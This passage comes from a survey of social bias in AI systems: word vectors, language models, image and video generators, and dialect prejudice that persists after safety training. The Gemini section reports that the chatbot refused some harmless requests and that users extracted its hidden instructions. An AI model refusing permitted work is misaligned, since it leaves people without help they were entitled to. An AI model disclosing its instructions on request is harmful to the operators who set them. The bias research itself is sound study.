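Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed that the repair mostly hid the bias. Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had the same lean. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original vectors, leaving out those gendered by definition, and had a program sort the repaired vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched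 the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair and 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the repair.

These tests used the most strongly gendered words, which are the easiest to recover. Some of them, such as "breastfeeding", relate to sex in ways that nobody would call stereotypes, so the figures overstate how much prejudice remained. Still, a program that ranks résumés can learn to prefer the words that men use about themselves without using "he", just as the program at St George's used surnames as a proxy for race. An auditor who checked only the gender direction would miss this preference.

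Arvind Narayanan had objected to such repairs for a different reason. In a blog post about the association test, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, he argued that algorithms have no good way to distinguish prejudice from knowledge, so "debiasing" a model's representation of language makes it capture meaning less well. He proposed controlling what a system does with the representation instead, much as people can learn not to act on a prejudice. A commenter on the post, Hal Daumé III, doubted that "male" is part of the meaning of "doctor". They disagreed partly about the word "meaning", but the choice between changing what a model has learned and changing what it does is also a practical one, and it came up again with language models.

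### Muslims and violence

Current language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the words around it, instead of giving the word a single fixed vector. They use these vectors to predict what comes next. Because there is no short list of vectors to inspect or correct, researchers mostly study what the models write.

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), the best-known study of religion, tested how GPT-3's continuations of a phrase changed with the religious group named in it. The model continued "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained a keyword related to violence, such as "shooting" or "bomb". With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", about 15% did, and no other religious group tested came near the figure for Muslims. The phrase is a common opening for jokes and does not itself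 suggest violence. The weapons and settings varied, which suggests that the model had learned a general association rather than memorized a few headlines.

They also had GPT-3 complete "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to…" 100 times. It answered "terrorist" or a related word in 23% of cases. When "Jewish" replaced "Muslim", it answered "money" in 5%. Adding praise to the first prompt reduced the share of violent continuations from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective. The praise changed the subject without removing the association between Muslims and violence. "Luxurious" was among the most effective adjectives because it steered the story towards expensive restaurants, while "calm" made no significant difference.

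OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to follow instructions and produce less toxic text, and called the new version InstructGPT. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) found that InstructGPT made the character in the prompt a violent criminal in about 3% of continuations that named Muslims, and in none that named Christians or Hindus. Part of the drop from the original 66% comes from stricter counting. Hemmatian and Varshney read the continuations that keywords had flagged. In 27% of these, the character was not the perpetrator, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. The 66% probably includes similar cases.

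They next replaced the word "Muslim" with invented names typical of each religion, such as Ayman Elamin. In 480 continuations, the model portrayed 18 people with Muslim names as violent criminals, compared with 8 people with Christian names and 4 with Hindu names. Bombs and terrorism appeared only in stories about Muslims, while armed robbery and domestic violence occurred for all three groups. These numbers are small, but they fit what Gonen and Goldberg had found in word vectors, since the retraining had weakened the link with the group's label more than with its proxies, such as names. Models have reacted similarly to dialect. Well-known names produced fewer violent stories than common ones, apparently because the model could sometimes draw on facts about the person.

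*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the tests on an early version of ChatGPT. When prompts named a religion, ChatGPT's bias against Muslims was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though weaker than GPT-3's. When prompts used personal names, ChatGPT and InstructGPT showed about the same bias.

All these models are long out of date, and the evidence on their successors is thinner. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), which calls the literature on religious bias scant, lists two studies from 2025 that again found models disproportionately linking Islam with violence and terrorism. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed what looks like the right test for current uses. It changes only the religion in loan applications, refugee claims and job applications, and compares the recommendations of six models, including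 GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. But the paper labels the numbers in its main results table "illustrative placeholders", so it cannot yet serve as evidence. Some association between Muslims and violence probably persists in newer models, but the 66% figure can't be taken as a description of them.

Models also treat religions differently in ways unrelated to violence. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* describes an experiment in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the prompt was in Arabic, English or Russian. Some differences are fair, since a story about a Muslim wedding should differ from one about a Hindu wedding. The field still lacks a systematic account of which differences are appropriate, and *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) calls for one.

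### Caste and religion in India

Researchers test for the stereotypes they know. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who may not think to test for caste and so miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. Caste is an inherited social rank that still shapes marriage and work in India. The government classes people as Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits, whom others once called untouchable), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, or "General", which covers everyone else.

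In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The rituals around these events usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Half of the prompts asked for the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers read every story and compared the results with the census.

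General castes dominated the stories. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, their share was 54 percentage points above their share of the state's population, and the smallest gap for births was 34 points, in Odisha. Hindus were overrepresented in all four states and for all three rituals, although they are already the majority and about 14% of Indians are Muslim. These stories harm Muslims and Dalits by erasing them, whereas the stories about bombers are insulting. A reader who learned about India from the ritual stories would hardly know that Muslims and Dalits lived there. The stories present the dominant group as the normal case, much as LAION seems to present white people.

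Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The effect on caste was inconsistent. In Rajasthan, asking for "another" birth story pushed General castes below their real share, while in Uttar Pradesh they stayed well above it. For religion, the requests changed little in three of the four states. In Odisha, the requests led to more stories about "tribal" rituals, but these named no particular tribes, and 18.2% of the Odisha stories contained invented caste names.

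One result went against expectations. Marriages between castes are still taboo in many Indian families, yet GPT-4 Turbo wrote about them far more often than they occur. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picks the bride's and the groom's castes independently. If group *i* makes up a share *p_i* of the population, the rate of mixed marriages would then be

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

If people paired at random, two marriages in three would be mixed among three groups of equal size. The model's output came close to what random pairing predicts from the states' populations. The model may therefore have been adding caste labels to a standard wedding story, with little regard for how caste restricts whom people marry.

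Seth and colleagues tested only GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023, but they expect other models to behave similarly because their training data is similar. The model-written training text in BhashaKritika contains Hindu–Muslim stereotypes, which suggests that the problem persisted in 2025, although this is a different kind of output.

### StereoTales

The broadest recent evidence comes from *StereoTales*, a 2026 paper by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Giskard. They were dissatisfied with the usual multiple-choice tests, which the best models now pass almost perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes. These tests measure whether a model can recognise a stereotype when a question presents one, but not what the model writes when nobody has mentioned stereotypes.

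Le Jeune and colleagues therefore asked for short stories. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a religion, a job or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 attributes with the 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the prompts' components into the other nine languages, and 23 models answered every prompt once in each language, producing about 650,000 stories. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character attributes that the prompt had left open.

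The analysis looks for attributes that occur together too often. For a fixed fact *a* and an attribute *b* that the model supplied, the measure is

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept a pair if its lift was at least 2 and a statistical test showed that it was unlikely to be due to chance. This left 1,580 different associations. Many are banal, such as the link between old age and retirement.

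The researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge which associations were harmful. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones each. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rank more highly had, if anything, slightly more harmful associations.

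The models made fewer harmful associations when told to avoid stereotypical depictions, but not when asked for diverse and inclusive characters. The second finding fits the erratic results of the requests for variety in India.

StereoTales also found the older stereotype linking Jews with money. In 12 of the 23 models, Jewish characters worked in finance disproportionately often, and in 10 models, high-income characters were disproportionately often Jewish. These results are a better guide to 2026 models than the 5% of GPT-3's answers that were about "money", though the two figures measure different things and do not show a trend. StereoTales provides less evidence about the stereotype linking Muslims with violence, because its attributes describe characters' identity and circumstances and would not record a violent plot.

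Language models can also link religion with race in strange ways. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Command R+, an older model from the Canadian company Cohere, generated profiles of people. It made 36 of 50 white people Jewish and only one Christian, and it made 22 of 50 Black people Muslim. When the prompt gave no race, none of the 50 people were Jewish or Muslim. The result for white people fits no common stereotype of them, and because the figures come from one model and so few profiles, the pattern may be a quirk of the prompt.

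Researchers disagree about how to separate religious bias from racial bias. The test set StereoSet lists bias against Arabs under race, while another, RedditBias, lists it under religion. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this difference when they combined 12 datasets for *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*. They classified bias against Arabs under race and bias against Jews under both race and religion. A model's score for religious bias therefore depends partly on how researchers sorted the examples.

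### Judging harm across cultures

In StereoTales, the language of the prompt changed which stereotypes the models produced. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, and an audit in English would miss most of these. In English, the models portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models associate with developing countries. Prompting in a language generally increased harmful associations about groups that are minorities where that language is spoken.

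The raters, however, were all British, and 89.9% of them were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because they expected raters from many countries to disagree sharply about the same stereotype, which would make the results less clear. They describe their counts as conservative, particularly for languages other than English. But sharp disagreement among raters can itself be a finding. If Dalit readers find an association degrading and everyone else finds it harmless, the median rating will be "harmless". This problem is worst for hegemonic stereotypes, which a panel drawn mostly from the majority is likely to mistake for common sense.

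The panel's standard can also overstate prejudice, because some associations it judged harmful have some basis in fact. It counted the associations of poor people with disability and of administrative support jobs with women, but disability often lowers people's income, and women hold most such jobs in many countries. A harmful association is therefore not necessarily false, and the count mixes prejudice with real statistical patterns, as word vectors did. The study compared the models only with one another and not with stories by human authors, so it does not show whether the models stereotype more than people do.

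Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, so Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the associations too. The models' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.62. On average, they rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about religion, immigration, income and education as less harmful. Education and income were among the attributes that accounted for most of the harmful associations in the stories.

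## When output is more stereotyped than the data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. The argument that models merely mirror society then fails, even if the data are accurate, because the model exaggerates the skew in the data. Researchers first measured it in software that labels photographs, where they could compare the output directly with the training data.

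### Why accuracy rewards exaggeration

Suppose 70% of the cooking pictures in a dataset show women, and a model has to name the cook's gender in pictures that give no other clue. If it always answers "woman", it is right 70% of the time. If it answers "woman" in a random 70% of cases and "man" in the rest, it is right only 58% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A developer who selects models for accuracy will therefore prefer one that answers "woman" for every cook when 70% of the cooks are women. Most pictures do contain clues, which limits the effect. If half the pictures show the cook's gender clearly, and the model labels those correctly and answers "woman" for the rest, 85% of its answers will be "woman".

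The exaggeration comes from having to pick one answer. Most models first compute a probability for each answer, and the usual training penalty is smallest when these probabilities match the proportions in the data, here 70%. A system that sampled answers from those probabilities would preserve the original proportions, but one that always picks the likelier answer turns 70% into 100%.

### Two measures of amplification

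Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, tested a model that names the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. For each activity, they took the gender that was in the majority in the training data and computed

amplification = its share in the model's predictions − its share in the training data

Zhao and colleagues found that women were 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 17 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are roughly the gaps between women and men.) The average over 212 activities was much smaller, at 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Amplification was stronger for activities that were already lopsided by gender in the training data. The researchers then adjusted the predictions as a batch to keep them close to the training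 ratios, which removed about 40% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. In one dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as male, although men are less common in those pictures than in the dataset as a whole. When the model linked ovens more strongly with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

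The measure also combines two different errors. A model may see a woman and wrongly report an oven, or see an oven and wrongly report a woman. Wang and Russakovsky compute them separately:

- from person to object: P(model reports oven | woman) − P(oven | woman)
- from object to person: P(model reports woman | oven) − P(woman | oven)

If a group and an object occur together less often than chance would predict, the method reverses the sign, so a positive result always means a stronger association than in the data. The method locates faults that the older measure could not. The model reported men too often in pictures with keyboards and keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, whereas the older measure had suggested only a stronger association between keyboards and men. The model also reported men too often in general, and correcting only that tendency reduced the older measure from 0.040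 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 after the batch adjustment by Zhao and colleagues.

Both measures compare a model's output with its training data, so a model that exactly reproduces a prejudiced dataset scores zero. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, removing amplification only brings bias back to its level in the training set. Where no correct answer exists, the result depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its bias score was 0.137 against an equal split of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia and −0.125 against US labour figures, the negative score meaning that its output was less stereotyped than the actual workforce.

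### Early audits of image generators

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, steered by a text prompt. Because the process is random, a 70% majority in the training data need not become 100% of the output. But most such systems use a setting called guidance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general. This makes the results match the prompt better but vary less.

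The first audits compared the pictures with the US workforce rather than with the training data. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion make 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. The classifier had to choose between white, Black and Asian, so the racial figures are rough. Real cooks are more likely to be white than real chefs are, but the model made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the model reversed the actual racial difference by showing white people in the higher-status job. This reversal is better evidence of a hegemonic stereotype than an exaggerated majority would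 be.

Some stereotypes appeared in people's possessions rather than their faces. The model showed an American man's car as new and shiny but an Ethiopian man's car as broken. Asking for an African man's "mansion" still produced a simple house. Bianchi and colleagues chose these pictures as striking examples, so the pictures do not show how often such stereotypes appear.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues studied 146 occupations without assigning a gender or race to invented people. They generated pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity. Then they counted how many of the pictures generated for occupations resembled the clusters associated with the word "woman". The table groups occupations into fifths by the actual share of women.

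| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Women are underrepresented almost everywhere, which suggests that the systems treat men as the default. If the systems simply exaggerated stereotypes, women would be overrepresented in the bottom row. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 was the most extreme of the systems. Its developers had noticed that filtering explicit pictures out of the training data made its bias worse, a side effect much like that of the blocklists for web text.

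The two audits disagree about DALL·E 2. Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones and genders in its pictures of occupations, and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues could access the system only through OpenAI's API, and could not tell whether a safeguard was changing their prompts.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial image generators from companies including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. Men appeared in 93.0% of pictures for typically male occupations, where they are 81.1% of US workers, and in 68.3% for mixed occupations, where they are about half. For typically female occupations, men appeared in 22.5% of pictures and are 17.0% of workers. The paper describes this last difference as too few men,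 but there were too many, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The generators therefore exaggerated male dominance and, if anything, slightly understated female dominance.

The models differed widely. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of pictures for male occupations and 37.5% for female ones, which is less stereotyped than the workforce. Runway's Gen-4 showed 46.7% men overall, close to an equal split, but 96% in male occupations and 4% in female ones. An auditor who checked only the overall share would have rated Gen-4, the most stereotyped model, as one of the fairest. Each of these percentages is based on about 25 pictures, so small differences between models mean little.

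For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in SD 3 Medium (2024). In the first three, at least 71% of social workers were men, although 82% of American social workers are women. SD 3 Medium did better on most typically female jobs, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. The share of faces classified as white rose slightly, from 56.7% to 62.0%. Gupta and Brown checked their gender classifier on only 50 pictures, and it agreed with a human on 48 of them. An error of that size could not explain the male majority among social workers.

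*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapted the word embedding test to 3,660 clips from OpenAI's video generator. Across 17 occupations, how strongly Sora associated a job with men correlated at 0.93 with the actual share of men in that job. For white people, the correlation was 0.83. Sora therefore ranks jobs much as the labour figures do, but these correlations do not show whether it exaggerates the differences, because they would be just as high if every gap were twice as large.

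### Do the generators amplify their training data?

A generator can differ from the workforce because its training pictures already did. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore compared Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection it learned from. For 62 occupations, they measured

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in generated pictures and *T* the percentage in training pictures whose captions name the occupation. The average was 12.57 points, which looked like strong amplification.

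But the training captions mentioned gender, while the test prompts never did. Web authors often mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Captions included it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The fair comparison is therefore with training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, and these are more stereotyped. Women appeared in 25% of all training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those without a gender word in the caption. They also appeared in 10% of the generated pictures.

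Restricting the comparison to captions without gender words reduced average amplification to 8.66 points, and also restricting it to captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 4.35. The second step removed mismatches of meaning, such as captions about company presidents when the prompt "president" produced heads of state. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the problem because many captions specified a gender. Among captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points.

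So most of the apparent amplification came from the comparison, and the model had learned its captioned pictures fairly faithfully. Users still see the skew, though, when they type short prompts such as "a photo of an engineer" and get pictures more male than the engineers in the training data. Rewriting captions to state men's gender as often as women's may remedy this. The wording of a prompt also affects the gender balance. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so an audit that uses a single phrasing can get either result.

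### Training on generated data

Generated pictures and text end up on the web, where developers collect new training data, and some developers generate training data deliberately. Small exaggerations could then accumulate. Suppose a model trained on data with a share *p* of women produces the share

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If *a* is 1, the model reproduces the shares in its training data. If *a* is 1.5, a 70% share of women in the data becomes 78% in the output. Training each new model only on the previous one's output raises the share to 87% and then 95%. Including original data in every training set limits this rise. If half of each set is original, the share of women in the training data settles near 79%.

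Rare groups can disappear from a model's output even if the model doesn't exaggerate patterns in its data. If a group makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model learns from 100 random samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes the group, and later models cannot recover it from generated data alone. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, lost rare cases first.

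Real training does not always follow this pattern. Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) that amplification stays limited when a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data, which corresponds to *a* = 1. For *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Tianwei Chen and colleagues replaced growing shares of two image datasets with Stable Diffusion pictures and trained new models on the mixed datasets. Bias rose in some tests and fell in others. The danger is greatest when developers train only on model output and keep only the most typical examples.

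### Gemini and corrections in the prompt

In February 2024, users who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers also produced people who were not white. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had overlooked prompts that clearly should not show a range. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The post did not describe the mechanism, but users who got Gemini to reveal its instructions reported that it added ethnicities and genders to their requests before passing them to the image generator.

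Google was responding to a real problem, since image generators depict nearly all software developers as white men unless someone intervenes. But adding words to a prompt doesn't change the model's associations, and it overrides them whether or not they are wrong. Varied pictures are a reasonable response to "a software developer", which leaves race and gender open, but the date and country largely determine what a soldier in Hitler's army looked like, even though the user never mentioned race. The pictures also misrepresented history and could hurt the groups they were meant to include, because they placed those groups among the perpetrators of crimes against minorities.

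Sun and colleagues found a less conspicuous form of the same fault in Sora. When they added an instruction to avoid bias, the output shifted towards women and Black people for every occupation. This reduced the skew for jobs that Sora associated with white men, but increased it for janitors and postal workers, whom Sora already associated with Black people.

Hidden instructions can also create bias. Many newer generators pass the prompt through a language model, which interprets it under a system prompt, a standing instruction that users do not see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight generators and found that the four with a language model were more skewed than the four without, though they also followed prompts better. Removing the system prompt weakened the association between occupations and gender at a stage before the image was generated. The comparison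 between the two groups is less conclusive because the generators differ in other ways. Park and colleagues also measured skew against an equal split, not against the training data.

Their remedy, FairPro, has the language model write a new instruction for each prompt. The model first identifies stereotypes the prompt might trigger, then keeps whatever the user specified and varies the rest. "A female data engineer" stays female but may be of any age or ethnicity. FairPro reduced skew, and the pictures fitted the prompts almost as well as before. However, Park and colleagues built their test prompts around occupations, where variety is nearly always acceptable. A prompt for a German soldier of 1943 doesn't state an ethnicity, but the historical setting implies one. FairPro would repeat Gemini's mistake unless the language model recognised this.

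## What safety training removes and what it leaves

Safety training, unlike the words that Gemini added to prompts, changes a model's weights, so it could in principle change the model's associations too. It has made language models much less likely to insult a group mentioned in a question. It has done less to change the associations that a dialect or a person's name triggers, partly because of how the training works.

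### What human ratings change

In the usual method, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, but subtracts a penalty when its answers stray too far from what it would have written before. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

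P_old(answer) × e^(r/β)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Answers that raters dislike become rare. If two answers have the same score, the odds between them stay exactly as they were.

Safety training works well for a question such as "What are Black people like?", because raters reject insulting answers and the model learns to avoid them. Suppose instead that a prompt quotes someone and asks for an adjective to describe the speaker. Before training, the odds of "lazy" against "intelligent" are 4 to 1 if the quotation is in African American English and 2 to 1 if it is in Standard American English, the variety that schools teach. If raters dislike "lazy" wherever it occurs, training might divide both odds by ten, giving 0.4 to 1 and 0.2 to 1. The model now usually answers "intelligent" for both speakers, but the odds of "lazy" are still twice as high for the speaker of African American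 English. To remove that difference, the reward model would have to penalize "lazy" more after African American English, which it can learn only from ratings that reveal the difference.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) report in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that common rating datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The ratings may even make the unequal treatment worse. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite a study by Mire and others in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English.

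### The same tweet in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to speech with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various next words. For an adjective *x*, the measure is the average over all pairs of

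log [ P(x | tweet in African American English) / P(x | tweet in Standard American English) ]

A positive value means the model links the adjective more with African American English. This is a swap test in which dialect is the marker of identity, and the prompt never mentions race. The researchers also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because real speakers differ in their topics as well as their grammar. The paper combines the results from the two sets, which were similar.

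Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 language models using adjectives from the Princeton studies, a series begun in 1933 in which Americans picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Ten of the models were versions of the older GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were the only ones trained on human ratings. In the older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. The overlap with human answers was largest for 1933 and almost at chance level for 2012.

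When prompts named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but their strongest adjectives for the dialect were all negative. To see what the human ratings had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, on a favourability scale from −2 to 2. The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when prompts named the race. When prompts used only the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but the pattern is what one would expect if raters had corrected only the stereotypes they could see.

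The paper makes two stronger claims that its evidence supports less well. One is that models trained on human ratings show stronger hidden prejudice. The measured strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this increase too was within the range of chance. The gap between how the model described African Americans and how it described speakers of the dialect clearly grew. The other claim is that the models' hidden stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. But the Princeton studies asked people about African Americans, whereas the models judged the author of a tweet. A fair comparison would ask people about the same tweets, and they might be harsh too. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues describe, people thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal and less educated when he used African American English.

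Hofmann and colleagues also tested two other explanations, that the models might produce negative associations for any dialect, or for any text that departs from standard spelling and grammar. They repeated the test with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text to which they had added noise. Neither explanation could account for the results. Individual features of African American English, such as the habitual "be" or "finna" for the immediate future, triggered the stereotypes on their own, though to very different degrees. Texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

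The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about the speakers. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most strongly linked to African American English, while psychologist, professor and economist were among those least strongly linked to it. The link between a job and the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. In imaginary trials for an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of Standard American English users. The second-smallest version of T5 was an exception to this sentencing pattern.

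These percentages are weak evidence about real courts. A system that convicts 62% of people because of an unrelated tweet is useless as a judge, whatever the dialect, and no court would ask it this question. But the differences do show that dialect can influence a model's decisions as well as its descriptions of people. Employers already use language models to screen applicants, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that such tools may read applicants' social media posts.

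Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and showed less prejudice when a prompt named African Americans, but they were more prejudiced against the dialect. A developer who checked only the first two measures would have concluded that the models were becoming less prejudiced.

### Ratings side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on newer models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI. All three date from 2024 and had safety training. Instead of measuring the probability of adjectives, the researchers had the models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They measured the gap between the dialects with

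d = mean difference in ratings / standard deviation of the differences

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When given one tweet at a time, the models rated Standard American English more favorably on almost every trait. The gap was largest for traits related to language (0.59 to 0.69 for articulation) and below 0.2 for determination.

The gaps generally widened when the models rated both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by 52% on average, but other versions of LLaMA did not show the increase consistently. The researchers argue that the side-by-side test is closer to real use, since a recruiter's software has to rank candidates against each other. But two candidates never submit the same sentence in two dialects. When two texts have the same meaning, a model can distinguish them only by dialect, and this may lead it to exaggerate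 the difference.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in, and report that this increased the bias, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. The increase appeared mainly when DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model rated tweets side by side. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the label slightly reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA. The two studies also conflict less than Kondapally and colleagues suggest. Hofmann and colleagues asked for words to describe African Americans, which is the kind of question that raters watch for. Kondapally and colleagues instead labeled the dialect of a tweet that the model was already rating, which may simply draw attention to the dialect.

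### Tests of implicit association

Dialect is one of many indirect cues. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight safety-trained models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The best model, GPT-4, had looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. It correctly identified 98% of the BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer.

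Their first test gives a model a list of words and two labels, such as the names Julia and Ben, and tells it to write one label after each word. The bias score is

(share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that do) − 1

If the list has seven words about home and seven about work, and the model gives Julia five home words and two work words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A perfect split along stereotyped lines scores 1. GPT-4 produced such a split when it had to choose "white" or "black" for each of 16 words. It gave "white" all eight pleasant words and "black" all eight unpleasant ones.

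That example is ambiguous because "black" and "white" are also colours, which English has used for gloom and purity for centuries. The scores were lower when the labels were typically African names, and there was no bias against Asian or Hispanic names. Making the model choose also exaggerates weak associations, as with the cooks in the photographs, so the score shows the direction of an association better than its strength.

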